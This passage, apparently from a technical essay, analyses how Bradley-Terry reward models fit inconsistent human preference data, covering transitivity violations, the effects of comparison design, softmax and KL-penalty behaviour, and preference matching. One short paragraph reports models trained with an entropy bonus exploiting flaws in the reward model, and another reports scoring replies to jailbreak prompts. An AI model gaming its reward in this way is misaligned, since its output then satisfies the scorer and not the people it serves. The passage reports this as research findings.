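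They also found that averaging can hide violations. After they pooled each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models satisfied both conditions. Pooling votes over prompts can therefore create either transitivity or violations that are absent from the individual prompts.

### A dataset that could settle the question

People's pooled Arena votes on text depart slightly from Bradley-Terry, in the direction we would expect from older experiments. We don't yet know whether people's votes on individual responses violate SST. We can't infer this from the results for AI judges, because a model's inconsistencies may come from its own errors rather than from the preferences it is meant to predict.

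A decisive dataset would have at least three responses to each prompt, with the same people judging every pair in random order. The responses would include an original answer, a slightly improved version of it, and a different kind of answer that is slightly worse than the original, because this combination is the most likely to violate SST.

Suppose the improved answer beats the original 85% of the time and the rival 75% of the time, and the original beats the rival 60% of the time. The effect would then be about as strong as in the rectangle experiment. With 250 votes per pair, a test would detect the violation about four times in five. A hundred prompts would need 75,000 votes, fewer than half the number of comparisons in Community Alignment. Detecting an effect as small as the one in the Arena votes would take thousands of votes per pair.

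Researchers should record who cast each vote and ask some people about the same pair again after a delay, to separate lasting differences in taste from wavering. They should also record ties separately, since nearly identical responses often tie. They should test each prompt before combining the results, and use one set of votes to choose suspicious triples and another to test them.

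## What a fitted reward does when no score reproduces the pairwise rates

Training a reward model always produces scores, even when no scores can reproduce the pairwise rates in the data. Some of the predicted rates are then wrong, and the loss function determines which ones.

For example, Si reports that in the experiment with 31 people, 83.9% chose KitKat over M&M's, 58.1% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, and 61.3% chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks. The first two rates correspond to odds of 5.2 and 1.38. Under Bradley-Terry, these odds multiply to 7.2, so KitKat should beat Fruit Snacks 88% of the time, far more than the observed 61.3%.

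With 31 voters, some of this conflict could be chance. If the true rates fitted Bradley-Terry, about 3% of triples would show a conflict this large, and Si had 680 triples to choose an illustration from. The calculations below treat the published rates as exact because they are meant to show what fitting does to rates like these.

### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of judgments between responses $i$ and $j$, $p(i,j)$ the observed rate at which $i$ wins, and $q(i,j)$ the rate that the scores predict. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss means maximising the log-likelihood

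$$\ell=\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,\big[p(i,j)\ln q(i,j)+p(j,i)\ln q(j,i)\big].$$

Raising $r_i$ slightly increases $\ln q(i,j)$ at the rate $1-q(i,j)$ and decreases $\ln q(j,i)$ at the rate $q(i,j)$. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to $r_i$ is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_i}=\sum_{j\neq i} n_{ij}\,\big[p(i,j)-q(i,j)\big].$$

At the best fit, this slope is zero for every response, so

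$$\sum_{j\neq i} n_{ij}\,q(i,j)=\sum_{j\neq i} n_{ij}\,p(i,j).$$

The left side is the number of judgments the model predicts $i$ will win, and the right side is the number $i$ won. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit this form of the condition to Stephen Fienberg. With a single pair, the condition reduces to the balance of pushes described earlier, and the model matches the observed rate. With several pairs, it guarantees only that the model matches each response's total number of wins.

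*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) states that these equations have a unique finite solution, apart from a constant added to every score, exactly when a chain leads from any response to any other in which each response won at least one judgment against the next. A response that won all its judgments breaks this condition, and fitting would raise its score without limit because no finite score predicts a 100% win rate. This is normal in preference data with two responses per prompt and one vote. Reward models avoid infinite scores because responses share the network's weights, and because developers stop training early or penalise large scores.

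A reward model shares weights across responses, so it can't adjust one response's score alone. Its last layer typically computes the score as a weighted sum of features. At the minimum of the loss, the predicted total of each feature over the winning responses matches the observed total. If length were a feature, for example, the model would predict the correct average difference in length between winners and losers, but it could still predict the wrong number of wins for a particular response.

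For the snacks, every score is free and every pair has 31 votes. The fit gives these rates:

| | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| KitKat over M&M's | 83.9% | 73.5% |
| M&M's over Fruit Snacks | 58.1% | 47.7% |
| Fruit Snacks over KitKat | 38.7% | 28.3% |

KitKat won 26 votes against M&M's and 19 against Fruit Snacks, a total of 45. The model predicts 22.8 and 22.2, which also total 45. It matches the totals for M&M's (23) and Fruit Snacks (25) too, yet its rates for KitKat over M&M's, M&M's over Fruit Snacks, and Fruit Snacks over KitKat are each 10.4 percentage points too low. The errors must be equal because the model matches every snack's total. If it underestimates KitKat's votes against M&M's, it must overestimate KitKat's votes against Fruit Snacks by the same amount, and the same is true of the other two snacks.

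The prediction in the second row is wrong in direction as well as size. A majority chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, but the model predicts that Fruit Snacks win 52.3% of the time.

### Why the order follows win totals

When every pair has the same number of judgments, the fitted scores rank the responses by win total. If $r_i$ is higher than $r_j$, the model predicts that $i$ does better than $j$ against every other response and wins more than half of their direct comparisons. So $i$ has the higher predicted win total, and since predicted and observed totals are equal, it also has the higher observed total. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the order is the same when the loss includes a penalty on large scores.

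The snacks' win totals are 1.45 for KitKat, 0.81 for Fruit Snacks and 0.74 for M&M's. M&M's beat Fruit Snacks head to head but finish last because they lose so badly to KitKat.

An old method for computing the fit, Zermelo's algorithm, shows how the win totals enter. It works with exponentiated scores, written $\pi_i=e^{r_i}$, and repeatedly replaces each one by

$$\pi_i=\frac{\text{wins of } i}{\sum_{j\neq i} n_{ij}/(\pi_i+\pi_j)},$$

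using the current values on the right. If all three snacks start at 1, the first step gives exactly their win totals, 1.45, 0.81 and 0.74. Later steps spread them out, because KitKat's wins came against weaker opponents than the other snacks faced on average, until KitKat, Fruit Snacks and M&M's settle in the ratio 2.77 to 1.10 to 1. Butler and Whelan describe the method as slow but reliable.

The only vote data the fit uses are the number of judgments per pair and each response's total wins. Hamilton and colleagues explain this with an argument from 1963 in which one vote changes sides on each of three pairs that form a cycle. Suppose instead that ten people switch from KitKat to M&M's, ten from M&M's to Fruit Snacks, and ten from Fruit Snacks to KitKat. KitKat now beats M&M's only 52% of the time, Fruit Snacks beat M&M's 74% of the time, and KitKat beats Fruit Snacks 94% of the time. These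 preferences are very different from the original ones, but each snack has the same number of wins as before, so the fitted scores don't change.

Hamilton and colleagues also describe the fit in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Many sets of pairwise rates would give the observed win totals, and the Bradley-Terry fit is the set with the highest entropy. That is a reasonable choice for someone who knows only the totals, but here we also know the individual rates.

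A softmax over the fitted scores gives KitKat about 57% of first choices, Fruit Snacks 23% and M&M's 21%. If each person has a fixed ranking, the M&M's share can't be that high, because everyone who ranks M&M's first also prefers them to KitKat, and only 16.1% of people chose M&M's over KitKat. The softmax share could exceed this limit because the fit raised the pairwise rate from 16.1% to 26.5%.

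Si gives one mixture of tastes that would produce the observed rates:

| Order of preference | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

In this population, KitKat gets 61% of first choices, Fruit Snacks get 39% and M&M's get none. Other mixtures with the same pairwise rates would give M&M's anything up to 16.1%. We can't say which mixture is right, because no one in the experiment was asked to choose among all three snacks.

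### The scores depend on which pairs people compare

The likelihood condition weights each pair by its number of judgments. If the rates fit Bradley-Terry and the comparisons connect all the responses, these weights affect only the precision of the scores. If the rates don't fit, the weights change the scores themselves. The table shows what would happen if a researcher left out one of the three pairs while people's preferences stayed the same.

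| Pairs compared | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit Snacks | Prediction for the missing pair | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 57% | 21% | 23% | – | – |
| Without KitKat–Fruit Snacks | 75% | 14% | 10% | KitKat wins 88% | 61% |
| Without KitKat–M&M's | 40% | 35% | 25% | KitKat wins 53% | 84% |
| Without M&M's–Fruit Snacks | 55% | 11% | 35% | M&M's win 23% | 58% |

The softmax share of M&M's ranges from 11% to 35%, depending only on the design. Collecting a million votes per pair would not bring these shares closer together. Checking the fit would not reveal the problem in the last three rows either, because the scores in each row reproduce that row's data perfectly.

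Smaller changes can also alter the fitted order. If people compare M&M's with Fruit Snacks more than 1.4 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs, M&M's move above Fruit Snacks.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* describes the fit as the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true rates. Distance is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a predicted probability is from the true one, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. In a simulation with 16 responses, increasing the data from 128 comparisons to 131,072 reduced the average error in the pairwise rates from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when Bradley-Terry held, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it did not. The scores approached the same target in both cases, so when Bradley-Terry did not hold, more data gave better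 estimates of a model that could not match the true rates.

In reward modelling, the pair counts often depend on which responses a language model generates. If a dataset forms pairs by drawing responses independently from some distribution, the fitted reward ranks each response by a weighted win total, which is its chance of beating another response drawn from the same distribution. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves this for direct preference optimization (DPO).

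It gives an example with three responses and two equally common types of user. The second response beats the first 50.2% of the time. The first beats the third 57% of the time, and the second beats the third 52% of the time. When the third response makes up 2% of the draws and the other two are equally common, the second gets the highest reward. When the third makes up 4%, the first gets the highest reward. A rarely drawn response can therefore change which of the other two gets the higher reward, although only because they are so nearly tied.

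To see how common such changes might be, the same paper used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. It estimated rewards for each political group from the answers, then calculated what the pairwise rates would be. For 306 questions (20%), changing how often each answer appears in the comparisons could reorder the win totals, and for 136 it could change the top answer. In half of the 306, moving 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough to reorder the totals. The respondents never compared answers in pairs, so these figures depend on the assumption that each group chooses by a softmax.

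### When users want different things

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was, what standard they applied, or a passing mood. A single score per response then has to combine judgments made in different contexts, and by the argument above it combines them by win total.

One example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes, but a minority need the information badly. Most votes favour responses that leave out the grant, so the fitted reward scores those responses higher, even though mentioning the grant would do more good on average.

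Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which the majority favours the response with the higher average utility in every pair, but the fitted reward still ranks some pair the other way. This proves that the order can be wrong even without the usual problem of a majority outvoting a minority. As with M&M's and Fruit Snacks, the margins against other responses outweigh the direct comparison between the two.

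Suppose each response has an average utility, and the hidden context adds random deviations that are independent and have the same distribution for every response. Under mild conditions on that distribution, the fitted reward provably ranks the responses by average utility. These assumptions describe careless or hurried annotators fairly well, but they describe lasting differences in taste poorly, because the deviations those differences produce aren't independent across responses.

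*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows how a third response can flip the order of two others. Half the users have type A and half have type B, with these rewards:

| | Type A | Type B | Average reward | Win total with two responses | Win total with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.498 | 1.35 |
| Second response | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.502 | 1.14 |
| Third response | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 0.51 |

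With only the first two responses in the data, the second gets the higher score. Adding the third response gives the first the highest score, even though the third is neither type's favourite. Both types prefer the first response to the third, so the first wins 86% of comparisons between them. The second wins only 63% of its comparisons with the third, because type A slightly prefers the third.

This can happen even though a softmax satisfies IIA, because the new comparisons change the scores. The same effect appears in the snack experiment, where M&M's would have ranked above Fruit Snacks if KitKat had been left out.

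Win totals also give annotators a reason to vote tactically. An annotator who wants Fruit Snacks to outrank M&M's can help by voting for KitKat over M&M's, even if they like KitKat less.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixed standards using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which half the judgments concern helpfulness and half harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, without indicating which standard applied. They then scored pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply higher in 52% of pairs, compared with 4% for the harmlessness model and 25% for the combined model. The combined model correctly predicted which answers people found helpful 68% of the time, against 73% for the helpfulness model.

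They propose predicting a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. A response that scores well by one standard and badly by the other should get a wide distribution. Judging each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution reduced the preference for harmful replies to 13% in the better of two versions, with helpfulness accuracy at 66%. This method penalizes divisive responses, which is sensible for jailbreaks but would be less welcome in the Pell Grant case, where the divisive response is the valuable one.

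### When the misfit does little harm

If a system needs only the order of the responses, the misfit may not matter. Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees the right order when every pair has the same number of judgments. Under this condition, a response that beats another also does at least as well against all the rest, so its win total can't be lower. In the earlier example, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time. The fit gives 66%, 66% and 79%, so each rate is off by 4 points but the order is correct.

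The guarantee also covers pairs of independently drawn responses, since each response's weighted win total then uses the same weights. It can fail when A and B face different opponents and never meet, because errors along the chain of comparisons that connects them can reverse their order.

A system that returns only the best response needs even less. KitKat comes first in all four designs in the table, so a developer looking for the most popular snack would have found it with any of them. But a response that beats every other response in direct comparisons doesn't always get the top score. In the example with types A and B, the second response beats both of the others but scores lower than the first.

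The result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model depends on the size of the score differences as well as their order. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two responses, the first with the score of Fruit Snacks and the second with the score of M&M's, which is 0.09 lower. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the tuned model would write the first slightly more often than the second. With a coefficient of 0.1, it would write the first 2.5 times as often, though most people prefer the second.

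### Residual checks on held-out pairs

A residual is the difference between an observed rate and the predicted one. Some common summaries of residuals can't reveal the misfit because the fit forces them to be zero. For example, each response's predicted total number of wins equals its observed total, at least when every score is free.

Calibration plots can also hide this misfit. They group pairs with similar predictions and compare each group's average prediction with its share of wins. In the snack data, the two predictions for KitKat, 73.5% and 71.7%, would fall in the same group. Their average is 72.6%, and KitKat won 72.6% of those votes. The model looks perfectly calibrated even though one prediction is 10 points too high and the other is 10 points too low.

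Accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. The fitted order agrees with 62% of the snack votes, while the best possible order agrees with 68%. A developer who saw only the 62% couldn't tell whether the model was wrong or people disagreed with each other.

A better check leaves out all the votes on one pair, fits the scores to the remaining pairs, and predicts the missing rate. The last three rows of the earlier table show the results. The predictions miss by 27, 31 and 35 points, compared with 10 points when all three pairs are in the fit, because the full fit spreads the conflict over all three. Holding out a random tenth of the votes on every pair would show only the smaller errors. The larger errors also have more sampling noise, since each prediction depends on two estimated rates, so they must still be compared with what chance would produce.

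Most preference datasets have too few votes per pair for this, but we can pool residuals over many pairs of the same kind. For example, we might separate pairs of similar responses from pairs of very different ones, as in the study of related chatbots on Arena. For each held-out vote, we subtract the predicted probability from the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), then average these residuals within each group. If the predictions are right, the averages should be close to zero. About 150 votes would usually be enough to detect a 10-point error in a group where the predictions are near 73%. The groups have to separate positive errors from negative ones, which would otherwise cancel, so grouping only by predicted probability isn't enough.

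How developers build a dataset can also suggest whether to expect a misfit. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that the rates fit Bradley-Terry exactly if, for each prompt, the winning response comes from one distribution and the losing response comes independently from another. The score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely a response is among winners than among losers. Pairing a strong model's output with a weak model's, and always labelling the strong model's output the winner, would meet this condition. Editing a bad response to produce the good one would break it, because the winner then depends on the loser. A dataset that breaks the condition may still fit Bradley-Terry.

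Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize a whole dataset with a single number, the share of the variation in predicted scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response's distribution. In one version of their method, it was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop reflects the mix of two standards in the combined data. A low value in an unfamiliar dataset would be harder to interpret, because inconsistent annotators can also lower it.

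Even if the scores pass every check on pairs, the top-scoring response can be the one people choose least from the full set. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes three equally common types of reader choosing among summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, and the other two each win half the time against each other. Bradley-Terry scores reproduce these rates exactly, so every residual is zero. The medium summary gets the highest score and a softmax share of just over a third. But if each reader chose from all three by a softmax over their own rewards, the medium summary would get only 22% of first choices, and the short and long summaries would get 39% each.

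## Applying the softmax to large sets of generated responses

Even without the problems described so far, a reward model's predictions for a large set of generated responses can be far off. This can happen even if people choose from every set exactly as Plackett-Luce predicts and the model gets every pairwise rate nearly right.

### How small pairwise errors add up

*Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2026) proves this by comparing two softmax models of the same $n$ responses. A response's weight is its exponentiated score. Both models give one favourite response a weight of $n$. The other $n-1$ responses each have weight 1 in one model and $1+\varepsilon$ in the other, where $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1.

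The rivals tie with each other in both models, so the models disagree only about pairs that include the favourite. A rival beats the favourite at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{1+\varepsilon}{n+1+\varepsilon},$$

and these rates differ by at most $\varepsilon/n$. When people choose from all $n$ responses, the favourite's share is

$$\frac{n}{2n-1}\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{n}{n+(n-1)(1+\varepsilon)}.$$

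For large $n$, the shares approach $1/2$ and $1/(2+\varepsilon)$. The theorem guarantees a gap of at least $\varepsilon/9$, however large the set. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the figures are:

| Responses | Rival beats favourite, weight 1 | Rival beats favourite, weight 1.5 | Favourite's share, weight 1 | Favourite's share, weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 13.0% | 52.6% | 42.6% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 1.48% | 50.3% | 40.2% |
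| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.15% | 50.0% | 40.0% |

With a thousand responses, the two models' pairwise rates differ by 0.05 percentage points, but the shares still differ by ten percentage points. If 100 people voted on one of those pairs, the most likely result under either model would be 100 votes to 0 for the favourite.

If we know only how far off the pairwise rates might be, we therefore need them to be accurate to 0.7 percentage points for 64 responses, and to 0.045 points for 1,000, to guarantee that every share is right within 5 points. Held-out accuracy can't detect errors that small because both models pick the same winner in every pair.

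Errors in the odds don't grow this way. By the earlier formula, a share is one divided by a sum of pairwise odds, so if all the odds are right to within a factor of 1.1, every share in every set is too. The rates in the table look close only because they are near zero, where a 50% error in the odds hardly changes the rate.

The favourite's share also depends on whether the errors are in the same direction. In the example, every rival's score is too high by the same 0.4. If each of the 999 rivals instead had an independent error of about that size, the errors would mostly cancel, and the favourite's share would be about 48% instead of 50%. The danger is a reward model that slightly overrates a whole class of responses, such as everything with a confident tone.

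Accuracy on the full set doesn't guarantee accuracy on its subsets either. Suppose three responses have true shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, and a model predicts 90%, 7.5% and 2.5%. Every prediction is within 2.5 points of the true share, but if a filter removes the first response, the model predicts a 75–25 split between the other two when the true split is 50–50.

Chierichetti and colleagues also show that, if the softmax holds, comparing two responses at a time is enough to learn the choice probabilities for every set, and the number of comparisons needed grows only slightly faster than the number of responses. Their method sorts the responses roughly by strength, groups those with similar weights, and links the groups through short chains of comparisons, multiplying the odds along each chain. But it has to choose each comparison based on earlier results. With comparisons fixed in advance, the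 number needed grows at least as fast as the square of the number of responses. Neither design works for a reward model scoring freshly generated responses, because there are no votes on those responses.

### What the temperature does to the rates

Dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax raises all the pairwise odds to the power $1/T$. Take again a response that beats each of 15 equally good rivals 70% of the time:

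| Temperature | Pairwise rate implied by the softmax | Share of first choices from 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 9% |
| 1 | 70% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.7% |

Only a temperature of 1 reproduces the preference rates that the reward model learned. A temperature of 0.1 multiplies every score by ten, so the softmax turns a clear but ordinary preference into a near-certain one.

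When the softmax has the wrong form, a temperature fitted to choices from sets of one size will generally mispredict choices from sets of other sizes. The reader described earlier, who keeps discarding the worst response, ends up with the favourite 27% of the time in a set of sixteen. A temperature of 0.5 reproduces that figure, but it predicts 64% for a set of four and 84% for a pair, where the true rates are 50% and 70%.

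A low temperature also magnifies errors in the scores. If the reward model overrates a response by 0.4, the response gets about 1.5 times its correct weight at a temperature of 1, and about 55 times at a temperature of 0.1. Sargood and colleagues derive a related result for steering a model by the exponential of a learned reward. When the steering is weak, the divergence between the intended and actual distributions grows with the square of the steering strength times the variance of the reward's errors.

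These objections to a low temperature don't apply when the softmax is only a rule for producing good output. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains language models on mathematics and code towards a softmax of rewards. It rescales the rewards within each group of eight answers to have a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies them by 15. If we ignore the reference model and an adjustment for length, an answer whose reward is one standard deviation higher than another's gets odds of $e^{15}$, or over three million to one.

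The softmax here keeps some variety among answers with equal rewards. On mathematics benchmarks, FlowRL scored on average 10.0% higher than GRPO and 5.1% higher than PPO, two common methods that maximise reward.

### The optimum of a penalised reward

Standard RLHF has a temperature too, the coefficient $\beta$ of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. For one prompt, the objective is

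$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

To derive the solution given earlier, write $r(y)$ as $\beta\ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and move it inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}=\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)},$$

where

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

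and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two are the same. Since $\ln Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the optimum is $\pi^*$.

$Z$ cancels when we compare two responses. If the scores reproduce the pairwise rates, the odds of the tuned model writing A rather than B are

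$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p(A,B)}{p(B,A)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

These odds equal the pairwise odds if $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to write A and B. At any other $\beta$, the two are equal only if the reference odds happen to equal the pairwise odds raised to the power $1-1/\beta$. The table shows how often the tuned model writes A, out of the times it writes A or B, when people prefer A 70% of the time.

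| Reference odds of A to B | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 1 to 10 | 19% | 35% | 99.8% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 83% |

According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the preference odds to the 10th power or higher. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta=0.1$, an 80% preference becomes 99.9999%. The paper also describes a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four answers get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes. If the scores matched those shares, the same $\beta$ would give the most popular answer a probability of 99.996%.

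Slocum and colleagues attribute this loss of diversity to the penalty, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward causes it and that the penalty only counteracts it. The formula supports the second view. Without a penalty, the top-scoring response gets all the probability, and a larger $\beta$ spreads it out. In principle, the penalty prevents complete collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that every response the reference model could write keeps some probability. In the 80% example, though, the minority's response keeps only 0.0001%.

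Slocum and colleagues correctly note that one coefficient controls both how widely the model spreads its probability and how closely it follows the reference model. They therefore split the penalty into an entropy bonus with strength $\alpha$, which rewards spread, and a penalty with strength $\beta$ for text with low probability under the reference model. The optimal probability of a response $y$ is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}e^{r(y)/\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ restores the learned pairwise odds, apart from the reference model's influence.

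The pull toward the reference model can itself remove variety. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out that if two responses have equal rewards, training leaves their reference odds unchanged whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model produces one of two equally rewarded correct proofs 99 times as often as the other, so does the ideal tuned model. They propose raising the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely produces. In this example, adding $\beta\ln 99$ to the rarer proof's reward, or about 0.46 at $\beta=0.1$, would make the two proofs equally likely. They report that their method made output more diverse without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

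These formulas describe the ideal result, which real training may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid, argues that a small $\beta$ can be worse in practice than in theory. If the network can't represent the target distribution, training tends to settle on a few valid answers, even though the target keeps the reference model's whole range of them.

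### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues took the learned softmax as the goal and asked which objective would produce it. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of response $i$, and add an unknown function $R$ to the reward:

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,\big(r_i+R(\pi_i)\big).$$

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so $r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_iR'(\pi_i)$ must be the same for every response. If the optimum is the softmax, then $r_i$ equals $\ln\pi_i$ plus a constant. Together these give

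$$R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)=-\ln\pi+\text{constant}.$$

The left side is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$. Integrating and dividing by $\pi$ gives

$$R(\pi)=-\ln\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The constants add the same amount to the objective whatever the probabilities are, so only the $-\ln\pi$ term matters. The average of this term is the entropy of the model's output, and its coefficient must be 1 because any other value would change the temperature. Preference matching is therefore the same as standard RLHF with $\beta=1$ and a reference model that assigns every response the same probability.

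Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses and found that, in practice, the reference model usually gave nearly all of a pair's probability to one response, while the reward model's predicted preference rates were much more even. The tuned model inherits the reference model's imbalance and may almost never write the less likely response, which they call preference collapse. They suspect that length is part of the cause. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so 20 extra tokens with a probability of one half each make it about a million times less likely.

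But such a gap between two wordings doesn't prove that an opinion is missing from the model's output. Longer answers also have many more possible wordings, whose probabilities add up. To show that a minority view has disappeared, one would have to compare the total probability of all the responses that express it.

On real text, pure preference matching made the output of OPT-1.3B (2022) unreadable and raised its perplexity from about 7 to 2,344. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, which makes about $3\times10^{23}$ strings of just five tokens. Even if every one of them scored 20 points below a sensible answer, the softmax would give them a combined probability more than $10^{14}$ times that of the sensible answer.

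Xiao and colleagues therefore match preferences only among responses whose probability under the reference model is at least some threshold, and keep the usual penalty for the rest. In theory this is harmless, because under the choice axiom, removing the gibberish leaves the odds between the other responses unchanged. But their formula applies the threshold to the probability of the whole response. At a threshold of 0.3, at most three responses to a prompt can pass, so the guarantee covers very few responses. More could pass if the threshold applied to each token, but their theorem doesn't cover that case.

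They tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their measure of success was the divergence mentioned earlier between the tuned model and the reward model, calculated on two sampled responses per prompt. These are the results with unscaled rewards, at the threshold that gave the lowest divergence:

| | Llama-2-7B, standard | Llama-2-7B, matching | OPT-1.3B, standard | OPT-1.3B, matching |
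|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 2.23 | 1.57 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| Average length | 108 | 254 | 89 | 241 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 | 6.64 | 6.78 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.84 | 1.57 |

The divergence fell by 30% and 24%. Xiao and colleagues report a larger drop of 41% for OPT-1.3B, but in that run they had multiplied the rewards by ten, so the target no longer matched the rates that the reward model had learned. The responses also became more than twice as long. Entropy fell, although the method is supposed to encourage variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the model on responses to which the reference model already assigns high probability.

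Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested a close variant of the pure method. They replaced the reference penalty with an entropy bonus, divided by response length so that the model couldn't increase the bonus just by writing more. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts.

At a learning rate where the standard penalty worked well, every model began to exploit flaws in the reward model, however strong the entropy bonus was. Slower training helped the smallest and largest models, but the smallest did about as well with no bonus. Each setting was run only once, so the differences between sizes may be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that a reference model helps by keeping the output close to text that the reward model can score accurately, and that an entropy bonus can't replace this.

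Preference matching also depends on Plackett-Luce. Xiao and colleagues extend their derivation to models that replace the exponential with another increasing function $g$, so that a response's share is proportional to $g(r)$. These models keep the key assumption, IIA, because the odds between two responses are still $g(r_A)/g(r_B)$ in every set.

Three of the same researchers later co-wrote *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which says that nobody yet knows how to define preference matching when people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also considers training a language model through a game that rewards it for writing responses people prefer to an opponent's. Shi and colleagues prove that even when Bradley-Terry holds, no smooth payoff based only on the relative target probabilities of two responses can guarantee that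 the target distribution is the game's only solution.

### Reproducing the shares or giving the best response

Suppose we did know the true first-choice shares. Whether a system should reproduce them depends on what its answers are for.

The case for reproducing the proportions is strongest when someone wants to know them. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that asks a language model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain might choose different menus for a 90–10 and a 60–40 split among customers, but a model that always names the favourite would give the same answer for both. On political questions, a model that gives millions of people the majority's answer could also make the minority's view harder to find.

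Variety also helps when a system can make several attempts and check them. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates, but a hard problem needs coordinates. If the model keeps those proportions, ten attempts will almost certainly include one with coordinates. With $\beta=0.1$ and equal reference probabilities, the chance is about 16%.

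But someone who asks a question usually gets one answer. If 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, and the system doesn't know which kind of person is asking, always giving A pleases 70% of them. Drawing A and B in proportion pleases only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). The loss can be greater in large sets. The earlier favourite beats each of its 63 rivals 70% of the time but has a softmax share of only 4%. If a system reproduced the softmax shares, people would prefer the favourite to the system's output 69% of the time. Shi and colleagues call it a natural requirement that a system output a response that beats all the others whenever one exists.

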